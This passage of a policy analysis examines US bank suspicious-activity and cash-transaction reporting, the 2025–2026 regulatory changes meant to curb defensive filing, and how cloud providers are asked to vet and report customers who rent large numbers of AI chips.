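GAO's 2024 study of CTRs measured their use without tracing outcomes, by relying on FinCEN's records of which reports law enforcement had opened. Institutions filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal 2014 to 2023, and by the end of that period agencies had opened about 9 million of them, or 5.4 per cent, through FinCEN's portal. The share rises only a little as reports age. Agencies had opened 5.7 per cent of reports within three years of filing, and 7.6 per cent of those from 2014 within nine years.

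Several large agencies mostly use their own copies of the data, so GAO also combined the portal's records with those agencies' records for fiscal 2023. Agencies opened between 3.9 and 4.2 million of the 167 million reports that year, less than 3 per cent.

The logs can overstate or understate use. The tax investigators' system records a CTR as opened when a page that includes it loads, whether or not anyone looks at it, but an agent can read the main details of a CTR in FinCEN's list of search results without opening the report. Agencies were also more likely to open CTRs that named many parties. They opened 52 per cent of those that named more than 50, compared with 2.3 per cent of those that named one to five. Some officials said such long reports were hard to interpret and tended to produce false matches, so the most frequently opened reports are not necessarily the most useful.

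Despite these faults, the logs measure use in a way that surveys cannot. GAO estimated that 91 per cent of agencies considered CTRs important to their work, but those agencies left the great majority unopened. They opened nearly 10 per cent of the CTRs from money services businesses in fiscal 2019 to 2023, but under 3 per cent of those from banks. The rates were lowest for petrol stations, restaurants and food shops, which take a lot of cash for ordinary reasons. A regulator could use these rates to exempt more low-risk businesses, and officials at three law enforcement agencies told GAO they would support that.

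Raising the threshold is a cruder remedy. Adjusting the $10,000 threshold set in 1972 for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and cut annual filings by at least 90 per cent. The IRS objects that 46 per cent of its new investigations had a main subject with a CTR below $20,000. This is weaker evidence against raising the threshold than it seems, because the same people may also have had larger CTRs, and because small CTRs would turn up often in investigations even if they were no more useful than large ones. Still, an agent can learn where a suspect banks as easily from a CTR for a $12,000 deposit as from one for a $100,000 deposit.

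A report can also be useful even if nobody opens it. Officials told GAO that CTRs push criminals into structuring, which banks then report on SARs. Between fiscal 2019 and 2023, institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year on SARs. From fiscal 2019 to 2022, agencies opened structuring SARs through the portal more than 450,000 times a year. Some of those were repeat visits, but investigators seem to open SARs far more readily than CTRs. FinCEN also logs access to SARs, so it or GAO could run the same analysis on them by type of filer and type of suspicion. This would show which kinds of SAR almost nobody opens, though it would not identify defensive reports.

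### Weak leads and a useful record

Few investigations start from reports. Anthony argues that if most reports help only after investigators already suspect someone, the government should get a warrant for that person's records and stop collecting reports on everyone else. He recounts that Fox, the former FinCEN director, once asked the FBI what it used the data for and was told the data was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address, which Anthony compares to using a phone book.

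An agent cannot demand records from a bank until she knows which bank to ask, and currency transaction reports (CTRs) can help her find out. In GAO's 2024 survey, three-quarters of agencies considered the account information in CTRs very important. The government can also send a suspect's name to thousands of institutions and ask whether that person has an account. FinCEN did this for 6,883 people in fiscal 2025 and received 64,259 positive replies, but the procedure is limited to money laundering and terrorism. Only a quarter of agencies told GAO that this procedure would have served them as efficiently as CTRs. About half said the same of bank records, and nearly two-thirds said it of suspicious activity reports (SARs).

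These answers suggest that the database mainly saves investigators time. The figures don't show how many crimes would go unsolved without it. Usage statistics are also not enough to decide whether the time saved justifies collecting so much information about people who haven't been accused of anything, because that depends on how much weight privacy deserves.

SARs are more useful as a searchable record than as leads. Thousands of them enter the database for every investigation that the most enthusiastic agency starts from one, but they name most of the people whom that agency investigates. Investigators do not ignore nearly all SARs, even though only 4 per cent drew an inquiry. However, millions of searches and satisfied users do not show that the typical SAR is useful. These figures also do not measure how much defensive filing there is, because a SAR that an officer filed only to be safe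 can still help an agent who searches for a name.

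## What US regulators have changed to reduce low-value filing

Since October 2025, the Treasury and the bank regulators have repeatedly told banks that they may do less. They have not changed the legal test of suspicion, so the compliance officer at the landscaper's bank must still report him if she has reason to suspect a crime. The changes affect other parts of her decision, and some of the most important are only proposals.

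| Change | Part of the decision it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on cash near $10,000 | Which alerts lead to a SAR | Issued October 2025 |
| Answers on reviews after a SAR | How much work a first SAR leads to | Issued October 2025 |
| Answer on notes about closed cases | The cost of not filing | Issued October 2025 |
| Statement on talking to customers | What the bank can learn before deciding | Issued September 2026 |
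| CI-FIRST | What the bank learns after filing | Announced March 2025 |
| Programme rules | The penalty the bank expects for a missed report | Proposed April and July 2026 |
| Higher dollar thresholds | Which transactions the bank must judge | Bills in Congress |

### The October 2025 answers

FinCEN and four bank regulators jointly issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which answers four questions. The agencies stressed that the answers changed no legal requirements and set no new expectations for examiners. They were mostly correcting habits that banks had come to treat as rules.

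The first answer says that cash deposits close to $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. This would spare the landscaper a report only if the teller had remembered nothing. Even then, the bank must have a programme designed to detect structuring, which can involve any amounts on any number of days. Its software will probably keep flagging customers like him, and the officer will still have to guess why he stayed under the limit. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright suggests that banks adjust systems that send near-limit deposits towards a SAR without any other sign of risk. Banks with such systems have the most to gain. A bank may still file if it prefers, and it keeps its safe harbour if it does.

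The agencies also said that a bank need not separately review a customer after filing a SAR on them. The 90-day cycle of follow-up reports began in October 2000 as what FinCEN called "a general rule of thumb". In 2012 FinCEN added a deadline of 120 days after the previous SAR, and over time banks came to see the routine as compulsory. Banks may now rely on their ordinary monitoring and file again only if it detects suspicious activity. Butler estimates that follow-ups make up roughly 15 per cent of filings, so dropping them could noticeably reduce the total.

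This change could also encourage some first reports. When a SAR committed the bank to months of extra reviews, an officer who was unsure about a customer had one more reason not to file. Now the first SAR creates less work. The bank also has less reason to close the customer's account afterwards, which helps the landscaper if he is honest.

The answer on documentation bears most directly on defensive filing. Banks do not have to record why they decided against a SAR, and if they choose to, a short statement will usually do. Norton Rose Fulbright calls this a reversal of longstanding guidance, whereas FinCEN says it had only ever encouraged such notes. Either way, a bank that drops the note saves only about 25 minutes per closed case, by FinCEN's estimate. At $100 an hour, that raises the extra cost of filing a SAR, compared with closing the case, from about $156 to $198. With a $100,000 fine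 and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the officer's filing threshold rises from 1.6 to 2 per cent. The change matters more at a bank where the note used to take longer than the SAR.

The officer may want to keep writing notes anyway, because if a regulator reopens the case in five years, a note may be her only proof that she asked about the trucks. Ten months after the agencies published their answers, FinCEN criticised old decisions of this kind in its order against UBS.

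### Talking to customers and hearing from investigators

A bank that is worried about breaking secrecy rules may avoid asking a customer about his money, which leaves it with less information for its decisions. On 2 September 2026 FinCEN and the bank regulators issued a joint statement meant to remove that worry. According to Morrison Foerster, the statement leaves the secrecy rules unchanged but lists things that staff may do, such as asking what a payment is for or telling a customer that a delay or restriction could relate to suspected fraud.

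If the landscaper responds with a bill of sale for his trucks, the officer has a much better reason to close the case. Some of the reports the Emirati central bank complained about would not have been filed if the institutions had obtained the documents first. The joint statement can therefore reduce low-value reports filed for lack of information, but it does less about those filed out of fear, since the officer still takes the blame if she believes a customer who is lying.

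IRS criminal investigators announced CI-FIRST (Feedback in Response to Strategic Threats) in March 2025 as a way to tell banks more about how investigators use BSA reports. Feedback could help a bank drop kinds of SAR that nobody uses, but news of cases that began with a SAR would be too rare for most banks to learn much from it. At the fiscal 2025 rate of one tax investigation for every 16,400 SARs, a bank that files 500 a day would hear of about 11 such cases a year, and a community bank that files one a week would wait more than 300 years to hear of one. Feedback on SARs that helped with existing investigations would arrive far more often, but it would still not protect a bank that stopped filing a useless kind of report and then missed a criminal.

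### The 2026 programme proposals

The Treasury says it wants to provide that protection with new rules on anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN proposed its version on 7 April 2026, and three bank regulators proposed matching ones. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) distinguishes between establishing a programme (designing one that suits the bank's risks) and maintaining it (carrying it out in all material respects). If a bank had established its programme properly, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it. The same limit would apply to significant supervisory actions, in which a regulator formally identifies a deficiency and expects the bank to make major corrections. Regulators would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking such an action.

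The proposal addresses the compliance officer's main fear, that one overlooked customer will contribute to a programme penalty. It also resembles treating poor monitoring separately from honest misjudgements, which could ease Takáts's problem. But the proposal (FinCEN, 2026) would leave several kinds of penalty in place. The limit covers only actions "based on the program rule", so FinCEN could apparently still fine a bank under the separate SAR rule for failing to file a report. Criminal liability, which accounted for most of what AmSouth and TD Bank paid, would not change. The limit also applies only to banks, so it would not have helped UBS's brokerage arm, though FinCEN asked for comments on extending it to other firms.

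Nor would it restrict action against a bank that had failed to establish a programme in the first place. The law firm Davis Polk points out in *Proposed AML/CFT program rules provide new framework for AML/CFT supervision and enforcement* (2026) that this includes failing to update a programme as the bank's risks change, already a common ground for enforcement. (AML/CFT stands for anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism.)

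More seriously, FinCEN does not define "significant or systemic" precisely enough for an officer to tell whether not filing in a doubtful case would later count as an isolated mistake, so filing remains the safer choice.

The standard may not be new. Davis Polk notes that existing guidance already separates systemic problems from isolated or technical ones. The legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2026) quotes FinCEN's director as saying in 2014 that the bureau brought civil cases over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". Baer was still describing heavy pressure to overfile four years later, so the policy evidently did not reassure banks, although a written rule would give them something firmer than a speech to cite in a dispute.

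The Federal Reserve (2026) published its own proposal on 7 July, after a six-to-one vote. The proposal adopts the same standard but omits the notice to FinCEN, and the Board did not explain why. WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026) reports that Governor Michael Barr voted against it because the standard was undefined and might make it harder for the Board to show whether a bank was complying. His concern is the opposite of the banks', because a bank that underfunds its programme, as TD did, would benefit if regulators found it harder to prove a failure.

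Where the notice to FinCEN does apply, it may do little for banks. FinCEN could comment on a regulator's plans but not block them, and according to Davis Polk it has about 225 employees, none of them bank examiners. The notice might even add to the penalties, because FinCEN may join more of the cases brought by other authorities if it sees more of them early. According to an article on Mondaq, FinCEN concluded two anti-money-laundering enforcement actions in 2025, compared with an estimated 35 by other regulators, state officials and the Department of Justice.

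Banks can't rely on any of this yet. The comment period closed on 9 June for the April proposals and in early September for the Federal Reserve's. Morrison Foerster's newsletter of 26 October still described them as proposals. On 17 November FinCEN proposed another rule, on the checks banks make on their customers, with 60 days for comment (FDIC, 2026).

### Higher dollar thresholds

Raising the dollar thresholds would take small transactions out of the system without requiring anyone to judge them. The *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* would double the main SAR threshold to $10,000 and triple the CTR threshold to $30,000. ABA Banking Journal reports that a House committee approved it 30 to 24 in January 2026, before it went to the full House. Benesch's *The “Streamline Act” Seeks to Raise Reporting Thresholds* describes a Senate bill that would make the same changes and also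 raise the $2,000 SAR threshold to $3,000.

The best guide to the effect is still FinCEN's calculation for GAO, in which doubling both thresholds cut SARs by 21 per cent and CTRs by 65 per cent. The fall in SARs could be smaller, because banks could keep reporting smaller sums voluntarily as a precaution. It could also be larger, because a $30,000 CTR threshold would remove customers' reason to keep deposits under $10,000, and with it the reason for many structuring reports. The landscaper's deposits would then probably have raised no alert, and the agent investigating the machinery dealer might never have found him.

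Law enforcement agencies similarly told GAO that fewer reports would give them less intelligence and harm their investigations. Their argument is stronger for SARs than for CTRs, because agencies open few of the CTRs they already have. Some industry associations supported the change because it would save banks money.

In *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, the House bill's sponsor predicts that the bill would cut banks' compliance burden by 60 to 80 per cent. That range is believable only as a forecast of the fall in the number of CTRs. At the 11 banks whose costs GAO studied, reporting of all kinds made up an average of 28 per cent of the cost of complying with the BSA. Those banks were not a representative sample, but on their figures even abolishing all reports would save less than half of what he predicts.

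The Treasury is also considering higher thresholds of its own. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that in September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the department might take account of how long a bank has known a customer. A bank that has served the landscaper for 20 years knows roughly how much cash is normal for him. But a rule that favoured long-standing customers would make long-established businesses more attractive for launderers to buy.

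Meanwhile, FinCEN is keeping one reporting threshold very low. In September it renewed an order that requires money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to Morrison Foerster. The renewed order covers a smaller area than the previous one.

### Reports drafted by AI

Banks could file more SARs even as the rules loosen, because AI is making the reports cheaper to write. If software drafts the SAR and staff need only 15 minutes to check and submit it, filing might cost $25. The officer's filing threshold would then drop to 0.25 per cent, from 1.6 per cent before the October answers and the software, even if she writes no note when she closes a case without filing. Regulators would have to cut the expected penalty by more than four-fifths to return the threshold to 1.6 per cent. If she still spends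 25 minutes on each note, closing a case costs more than filing, and the bank has reason to file on every case it investigates.

AI could also write the notes, which would restore some of the balance. Better monitoring software might distinguish innocent customers from guilty ones more accurately, leaving fewer doubtful cases. The effect on filing volume therefore depends partly on whether banks use AI mainly to examine customers or to produce paperwork.

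The April proposal encourages both uses. When considering action against a bank, FinCEN's director would count effective use of AI in the bank's favour, along with giving investigators highly useful information. But banks rarely learn which of their SARs were useful, so a bank that wants credit may find it easier to point to how many it filed. FinCEN also says it shares banks' concerns about having to apply regulators' principles for managing model risk to their anti-money-laundering programmes. Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026) reports that two House Republicans urged FinCEN in June 2026 to let banks use AI throughout those programmes.

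### Whether banks and examiners have changed their behaviour

It is too early to tell from the filing figures whether banks have responded. Fiscal 2025 ended just over a week before the October answers, and less than three months of calendar 2025 came after them. Full-year figures for 2026 do not exist yet.

The total number of SARs will be a poor guide to whether the October guidance has worked, because fraud and AI could push it up even as banks file fewer defensive reports. Counts of follow-up SARs and of reports that cite only structuring would be more informative, since the guidance dealt with both. A sharp fall in these at banks whose other filings kept growing would suggest that the guidance had worked. FinCEN would have to publish the follow-up counts separately.

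Examiners will have a large influence on the outcome. Their manual already points them to the October answer on documentation. But Davis Polk expects examiners at different agencies to interpret the proposed standard differently, and the consultancy K2 Integrity thinks much will depend on how supervisors apply it. Examiners already criticize many of the problems that FinCEN gives as examples of material failures, such as controls that staff do not perform consistently or on time.

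The proposals also do not cover most of the pressure examiners put on banks. GAO found that regulators cited about 23 per cent of the banks they supervised for BSA violations each year from fiscal 2015 to 2018, and that only a small percentage of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's BSA programme itself. FinCEN's definition of a significant supervisory action excludes examiners' observations, suggestions and informal comments. An examiner could therefore ask why a bank filed fewer SARs than its neighbours without having to notify FinCEN, and the bank could still file more because that was the easiest response.

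## What cloud providers have been asked to report about AI customers

The table lists four ways that researchers and the US Commerce Department have designed for the government to learn who rents large numbers of AI chips. None fully copies the SAR duty. The first two are only proposals, and would make providers report on customers. The other two are export rules, under which the government learns about a customer mainly because somebody needs a licence.

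| Scheme | What triggers the duty | What the government receives | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYC for large customers | An amount of computing, then a match with a "high-risk" profile | A report on the customer | None given | Researchers' proposal, 2023 |
| Reports on foreign training runs | "Knowledge" that a deal could train an AI model of concern | A report on the customer and the training run | 15 days | Proposed rule, January 2024 |
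| Conditions for selling chips to China | An application for a licence | A list of intended remote users | With the application | Final rule, January 2026 |
| Limits on remote access | "Knowledge" that a data centre serves certain foreign companies above a set capacity | A licence application, and separate reports on some chip shipments | Before the transaction, or 90 days for existing services | In force since 19 November 2026 |

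### Egan and Heim's proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud providers run know-your-customer checks on their largest customers. At the time, US export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting, partly because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. The checks would also show the government who was building the most powerful models in the United States.

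Providers would have to check a customer based on an objective measure, the total number of operations that the customer's rented chips perform. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the number used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Providers can work out a customer's total from their bills. An Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. If a customer rents 10,000 of them for 90 days, the provider bills for 21.6 million chip-hours, or at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

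That figure is a maximum, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the customer would have used about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator would have to specify which number counts. Egan and Heim also note that experiments and repeated attempts can bring a project's total to two to four times what the final training run uses, so a customer could cross the threshold even if the final run stayed well below it.

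They do not expect many borderline cases. Most customers use far less computing than the threshold or far more, and anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team first. For borderline customers, a provider could set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. It would end the access of any customer who reached the threshold before it had finished its checks.

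The checks resemble a bank's. The provider would collect the customer's registration documents and the names of its directors, senior managers and owners, and verify them against government registers. It would also ask in general terms what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. Afterwards it would watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer that had said it was running a finished model.

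Providers would infer what they could from the number and type of chips, how the chips were connected and how long they ran, without having to read customers' code or data. This would protect customers' secrets but leave providers unable to verify much of what customers say. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which is designed to make it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data.

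Of the customers they check, providers would report only those who match "high-risk" profiles defined by the government. The reports would go to a new unit in the Commerce Department. Some of the suggested criteria are easy to look up, such as whether a customer is on a sanctions list or on the Entity List of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. Others require judgement, such as whether a customer has "significant ties" to a country of concern or whether the source of its funding is clear.

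The reporting trigger therefore falls between a measurable fact and a suspicion. The provider would judge how well a customer fits the government's description, which is a narrower task than deciding whether the landscaper's deposits have an innocent explanation. Egan and Heim give no deadline for reports and no amount for fines, but they want the government to be able to order a provider to suspend a customer who breaks the rules.

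### What the proposal took from banking

Egan and Heim took most of their listed duties from the Bank Secrecy Act, including the checks on owners, the extra scrutiny of risky customers and the continued monitoring. They also drew lessons from how banks and their customers responded to the act. Regulators did not enforce its reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Filings rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim conclude that compute regulators should be willing to impose "non-trivial penalties for deliberate non-compliance" while coaching providers.

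The banking example is more relevant to reports with objective triggers than to reports based on suspicion. The reports that banks neglected before 1985 were about cash, so any missing report was a clear breach. A cloud provider that misses a customer's "significant ties" may have made a reasonable mistake. The word "deliberate" would protect that provider if regulators applied it strictly, but the banks' experience with "wilful" violations shows that a legal standard may not reassure a compliance officer.

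Bank customers split up their cash to stay below the reporting threshold, and an AI developer could similarly divide a project into parts that each fall below the threshold for compute, or spread it over several providers. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to detect this, and they ask the government for guidance on how competitors could do so without breaking antitrust law. They do not propose a safe harbour like the one that protects banks from customers' lawsuits.

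A developer could also hide behind a shell company. Egan and Heim hoped that a new FinCEN rule requiring most small US companies to name their owners would reduce this risk. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so the rule would help providers less than Egan and Heim expected.

Egan and Heim address the problem of excessive information only when setting the threshold. They warn that a threshold low enough to cover every AI model would produce too much information to be useful. They also expect a high threshold to keep costs down, since it would affect only a few customers of a few large providers. They cite an estimate that complying with financial crime rules cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. But they do not include defensive filing among the lessons they draw from banking, and a provider could file defensively even if it had only 20 customers above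 the threshold.

### The reporting duty proposed in January 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a single rule to carry out two presidential orders. In the first, in January 2021, President Trump ordered the department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of people opening accounts, as a defence against foreign hackers. Egan and Heim suggested building on this, with light checks on all customers and full checks on those above their threshold. The second, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, added a duty to report foreign customers who train certain large models.

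A US provider would have had to report a transaction with a foreign customer if it had "knowledge" that the transaction resulted or could result in the training of a large AI model that could aid malicious cyber activity. That activity included finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up passwords and controlling an attack remotely. The provider would also have had to report a harmless contract that later changed so that it could result in such a model.

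Providers would have had to send the report to the Commerce Department within 15 days. It would have included the customer's name, contact and payment details, and security measures, along with a description of the training run that gave its expected number of operations and its start and end dates. Providers would also have had to require their foreign resellers to pass on the same information. Banks have 30 days to file a SAR and do not have to find out about the customer's security measures.

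Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions for a model of concern separately and revise them over time. Biden's order temporarily defined such models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre. An H200 performs at most about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so such a cluster would need about 50,000 of them. Under this definition, the reporting requirement would have depended mostly on measurable facts, so providers would not have had to predict, before a customer trained a model, what it might be able to do.

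The word "could" also broadened the duty. A provider that rents 50,000 connected chips to a foreign company knows that the company could train a very large model, even if the company's stated use in the contract is answering customers' questions. The duty would apply even if the provider suspected no wrongdoing, and most companies that train such models have no plans to hack anyone. The provider usually could not inspect the software to check how the company was using the chips, because cloud contracts and confidential computing prevent that.

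A cloud provider that failed to report could have been fined far more than a bank that misses a SAR. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which the maximum civil fine was then roughly $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $50 million training contract, the maximum would in principle be $100 million. A bank's fine for one missed SAR cannot exceed $286,184, however large the transaction. A wilful violation of the emergency powers act is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

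Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The revocation did not withdraw the proposed rule or cancel the 2021 order, so Commerce still had to require providers to check identities. But the instruction to collect reports on training runs came from Biden's order, so the reporting duty lost its legal basis before any provider had to comply. Reviving it would take a new order, a new law or a different legal argument.

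### Lists of remote users in chip-licence applications

In January 2026 a different part of export policy produced a small duty to disclose cloud customers. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had by default refused licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its new rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) allows it to decide case by case on chips below certain limits, including the H200. The main limit is 21,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's capacity.

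*BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists several conditions that a license applicant must meet. Among other things, the applicant must describe the know-your-customer (KYC) procedures the buyer will use to keep military and other prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. The applicant must also give BIS a list of any intended remote cloud users in China, Belarus, Cuba and several other countries.

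The trigger is objective because it depends on an application and the users' location. It has no minimum amount of computing, so a company that planned to rent a single chip would apparently belong on the list. The seller has to get the names from the buyer because it may never deal with the buyer's customers. A seller that knowingly left out a customer would risk a penalty for a false statement. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil fine is again roughly $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction.

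### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A list of this kind tells BIS nothing about a Chinese company that rents chips in, say, Malaysia. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover the provision of cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to narrow this gap. It announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

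The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to certain foreign companies. These foreign companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide on applications case by case. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented on it.

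A volume is significant above 12,000,000 TPP. To find a chip's TPP, we multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Using Nvidia's published speeds, the sums are:

| Nvidia chip | Speed × bits | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H200 (2024) | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
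| B200 (2024) | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 334 |

At 15,832 TPP each, it takes 758 H200s to reach 12,000,000, or about 95 servers with eight chips each. The threshold in Biden's order required a cluster about 67 times as large. At 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, 758 H200s would take more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. TPP measures only how fast the chips can work, so a customer who rents 758 of them for a week uses the same TPP as one who rents them for a year.

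Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS can apply the threshold across "linked data centers", which share work and copy data as though they were one. This makes it harder to evade the rule by renting 400 H200s in each of two linked buildings, but it does not obviously cover a customer who rents 400 from each of two unrelated providers, neither of which would see what the customer rented from the other.

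### What a provider has to know

The size of the deployment and the location of the parent company are measurable facts. "Knowledge" depends on the provider's state of mind, and it requires more certainty than the suspicion that obliges a bank to report. Under the export regulations, a company has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer this awareness when a company ignores facts it has or deliberately avoids finding out. A bank officer who thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance of wrongdoing may still have to file a SAR if she cannot explain the activity, but a provider with the same level of suspicion about a customer's parent would not normally have knowledge.

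The provider can't avoid asking, because BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a provider that discovers a Chinese investor with a 30 per cent stake has more checking to do but may not need a licence.

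The task is harder because commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, don't need a licence. A customer can use the same chips to run a recommender system and to train a language model on the same day. A provider that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its customer is doing with the chips, which Egan and Heim thought providers would struggle to verify.

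Knowledge gained later also matters. If a data centre bought its chips without a licence and then begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence. Morrison Foerster says this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already provided such services before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a company that needs new chips every year. Violations can also lead to penalties under the Export Control Reform Act.

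### Which reports the November rule requires

The rule regulates remote access through licences. A provider that applies for one has to identify the customer and the intended use, so the government learns about the customer before the transaction. The licence requirement does not oblige providers to report customers who merely look suspicious.

The rule mentions reports in connection with a separate restriction on shipping chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion. Chips going to US-based companies or their subsidiaries are exempt if "certain reporting requirements are met", according to the BIS summary.

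Accounts differ on who has to send these reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that US companies are exempt as long as they file monthly reports, which suggests that the company receiving the chips must file them. The law firm Morrison Foerster says that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file them. Its version is more likely to be right, because it is more specific and because export rules usually place duties on whoever moves the goods. Often the exporter and the recipient will be the same company, as when a US cloud provider ships its own chips to its own data centre in Singapore. If a server manufacturer ships the chips to the provider, the two accounts put the duty on different companies.

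On either account, the trigger is objective. The report is due because chips went to one of five countries under the exemption, whether or not anyone suspects the customers who will eventually rent them. It therefore resembles a currency transaction report more than a SAR.

### Gaps and objections

The rule seems to have little effect on data centres in the United States, because it regulates the movement of chips and BIS describes its purpose in terms of data centres overseas. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia may therefore need no licence under it. Congress has considered a broader approach. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill would bring remote access under export-control law, but the House vote alone does not change what providers must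 do.

Companies can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises them to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity across sites. A provider that serves both Chinese and other customers may have to separate the computing it sells to each. The wording also leaves some doubt about whose use to add together, since the summary refers to "companies" and a later passage to "an entity". Ten Chinese customers with 100 H200s each would exceed the threshold together but not separately. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past deals "contestable", which gives providers a reason to worry about customers they accepted before the rule.

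### Two invented customers

The schemes would cover very different customers. Suppose a US cloud provider has a data centre in Malaysia, and a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent wants to rent 1,000 H200s there for 90 days to train a language model. In that time the chips could perform at most 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well below common estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Egan and Heim's scheme would require neither a full KYC check nor a report, despite the Chinese parent. The 2024 proposal would not have required a report either, if Commerce had kept the temporary definition. But 1,000 H200s amount to 15.8 million TPP, so supplying them would require a licence under the November rule.

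Suppose a French company rents 60,000 H200s for three months to train a much larger model. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would check the company but probably not report it unless it matched a high-risk profile. The 2024 proposal would have required a report if the model could aid hackers. The November rule's limit on remote access would not apply, because France is not on the list.

If the provider suspects that the Singaporean company is hiding its Chinese parent, the November rule requires it to investigate until it is reasonably confident of the answer, apply for a licence or turn the customer away. Reporting its doubts to the government does not allow it to supply the chips, whereas the landscaper's bank can file a SAR on a doubtful customer and keep the account open.

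## How technology companies have behaved when reporting users to authorities

Some companies that rent out AI chips already have to report crimes to the authorities. US law requires online providers, from social networks to cloud storage services, to report the sexual exploitation of children when they learn of it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run since 1998 by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit funded mostly by the government. NCMEC tries to work out where the offender or the child is and sends the report to the police there, whereas FinCEN mostly leaves investigators to search for the SARs they need.

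### What providers must report

The duty to report begins when a provider has "actual knowledge" of an apparent crime. According to *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026), the law does not require a provider to look for exploitation, to remove material after reporting it, or to send timely and substantive information. Shehan is a vice-president of NCMEC, which wants Congress to tighten these rules. Under the current rules, a provider that never looks has nothing to report and breaks no rule, whereas a bank breaks the law if it leaves most of its transactions unmonitored, as TD did.

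The reporting duty used to centre on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images and videos of abuse. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (REPORT Act, 2024) added child sex trafficking and enticement, meaning persuading a child to take part in sexual acts. It also raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $600,000, or $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users. The maximum for later failures rose from $300,000 to $850,000, or $1 million for providers of that size.

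Reporting rose sharply where it had previously been voluntary. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports about child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. The higher fines had no such obvious effect on reporting in general. Senator Blackburn's office (2025) published letters to Google, Microsoft, Discord and X about a sharp decline in their reports since the act passed. Blackburn, one of the act's sponsors, found the decline puzzling.

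A company can file fewer reports without reporting less, because it decides how to group what it finds. Discord, for example, is combining its reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

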